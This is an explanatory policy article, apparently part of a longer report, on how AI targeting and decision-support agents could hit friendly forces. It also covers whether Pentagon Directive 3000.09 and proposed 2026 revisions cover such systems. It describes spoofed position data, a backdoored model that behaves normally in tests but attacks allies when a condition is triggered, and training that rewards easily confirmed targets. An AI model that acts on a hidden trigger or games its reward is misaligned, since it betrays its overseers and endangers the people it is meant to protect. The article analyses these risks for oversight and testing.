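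Homeland Security News Wire argues that AI makes data a military target. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which gives their owners a reason to combine military sources with commercial and public ones. This gives false data more ways to get in. For example, an agent that placed friendly supply ships on its map from public AIS broadcasts could be misled by the false positions that researchers have recorded off several coasts. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Chinese ship as an example of the risk in combining sources, but the case is a poor example of deception because, by CNN's account, nobody had corrupted the data.

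Rosen and Anderson-Samways list other ways such systems could fail. Misleading inputs such as spoofed sensor data could cause misidentification. An adversary could also tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but targets allied forces when a certain condition occurs. Unlike a false friendly position, such tampering could make an agent attack its own side even if its map were correct. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with frontier models and that such failures "could plausibly" affect military operations. They do not cite an operation in which one led to friendly fire, and the example of a model targeting allied forces is their own.

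They also warn that careless training could teach a system to favor low-value targets that are easy to confirm. This could especially endanger friendly forces, because a friendly vehicle missing from the map may be close to its own side's cameras and radars, which would give the agent clearer data on it than on a hidden enemy. If developers rewarded the agent for well-confirmed targets, it could rank that vehicle first. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

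Finally, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect officers who rely on AI recommendations to lose some of their ability to assess a situation on their own. The loss would matter most when spoofing or jamming made the agent unusable and officers had to work out friendly positions by radio. This is still a forecast, since measuring the loss would require following officers over several years.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

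The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive aims to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, according to the 2012 text that the Federation of American Scientists quoted. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, including their own troops. The directive's list of possible causes includes human error, lost communications, software faults, enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

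Weapons covered by the directive must undergo realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from the operator. Changes to a weapon after its initial operational testing require new tests, which would be demanding for an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying language model every few months. The directive does not set a maximum error rate or require a test with false friendly positions. One test team could reasonably count these as realistic countermeasures, but another could leave them out.

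The policy also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. According to an older edition of the briefing (Congressional Research Service, 2024), the policy calls for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could meet this requirement by activating an autonomous weapon in an area that the map correctly shows to be free of friendly troops. If a friendly unit entered the area an hour later but the map showed it somewhere else, the commander's judgement would no longer match the situation.

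It is less clear whether the directive covers an agent that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that it does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action. But the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those whose software identifies and ranks possible targets for an operator. Coverage therefore seems to depend largely on whether the agent is part of a weapon or of a separate decision-support system.

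| Agent's role | Does the directive apply? | What this means for a false friendly position |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets in an autonomous weapon | Yes | Realistic tests should include enemy deception |
| Proposes targets to the crew of one weapon, as part of that weapon | Probably, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Tests of the weapon should include the agent |
| Proposes targets at a headquarters, for many weapons | No, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The weapon can pass every test and still hit the friendly unit |

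The strike near Kandahar in 2001 shows why the last row matters. According to the published account, the satellite-guided bomb hit the coordinates it was given, so testing the bomb would not have prevented the deaths. The same would be true of a modern missile if an AI agent at headquarters gave it a friendly unit's position.

Other rules still apply to such a strike, including the law of war and the rules of engagement, but they govern the people who order it. CNN's sources said that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. One unnamed person familiar with military policy said there are no clear guidelines to ensure that human involvement in targeting will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. This agrees with what Rosen and Anderson-Samways found in the directive.

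### Changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the US president ordered the defence secretary, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest version whose contents are public.

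CSIS recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring a headquarters agent under the same testing requirements as a missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Both proposals come from outside the Pentagon. The revision could also loosen the policy, because, according to Arms Control Today, the order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

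Congress has considered a more direct solution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in a House committee's markup that would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This wording would clearly cover an agent that only proposes targets. But the provision is only part of a bill, and the quoted passage leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon.

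Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend Directive 3000.09 to cover decision-support systems. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, along with legal reviews and readable logs of the system's reasoning. The logs would help investigators afterwards, but a lawyer or accountable officer who had only the agent's map could not detect a displaced friendly symbol. The memo's recommendations to harden these systems against manipulation and to test them in realistic simulated exercises address this danger more directly. In such exercises, the organisers could falsify friendly positions and see whether the agent or its operators noticed.
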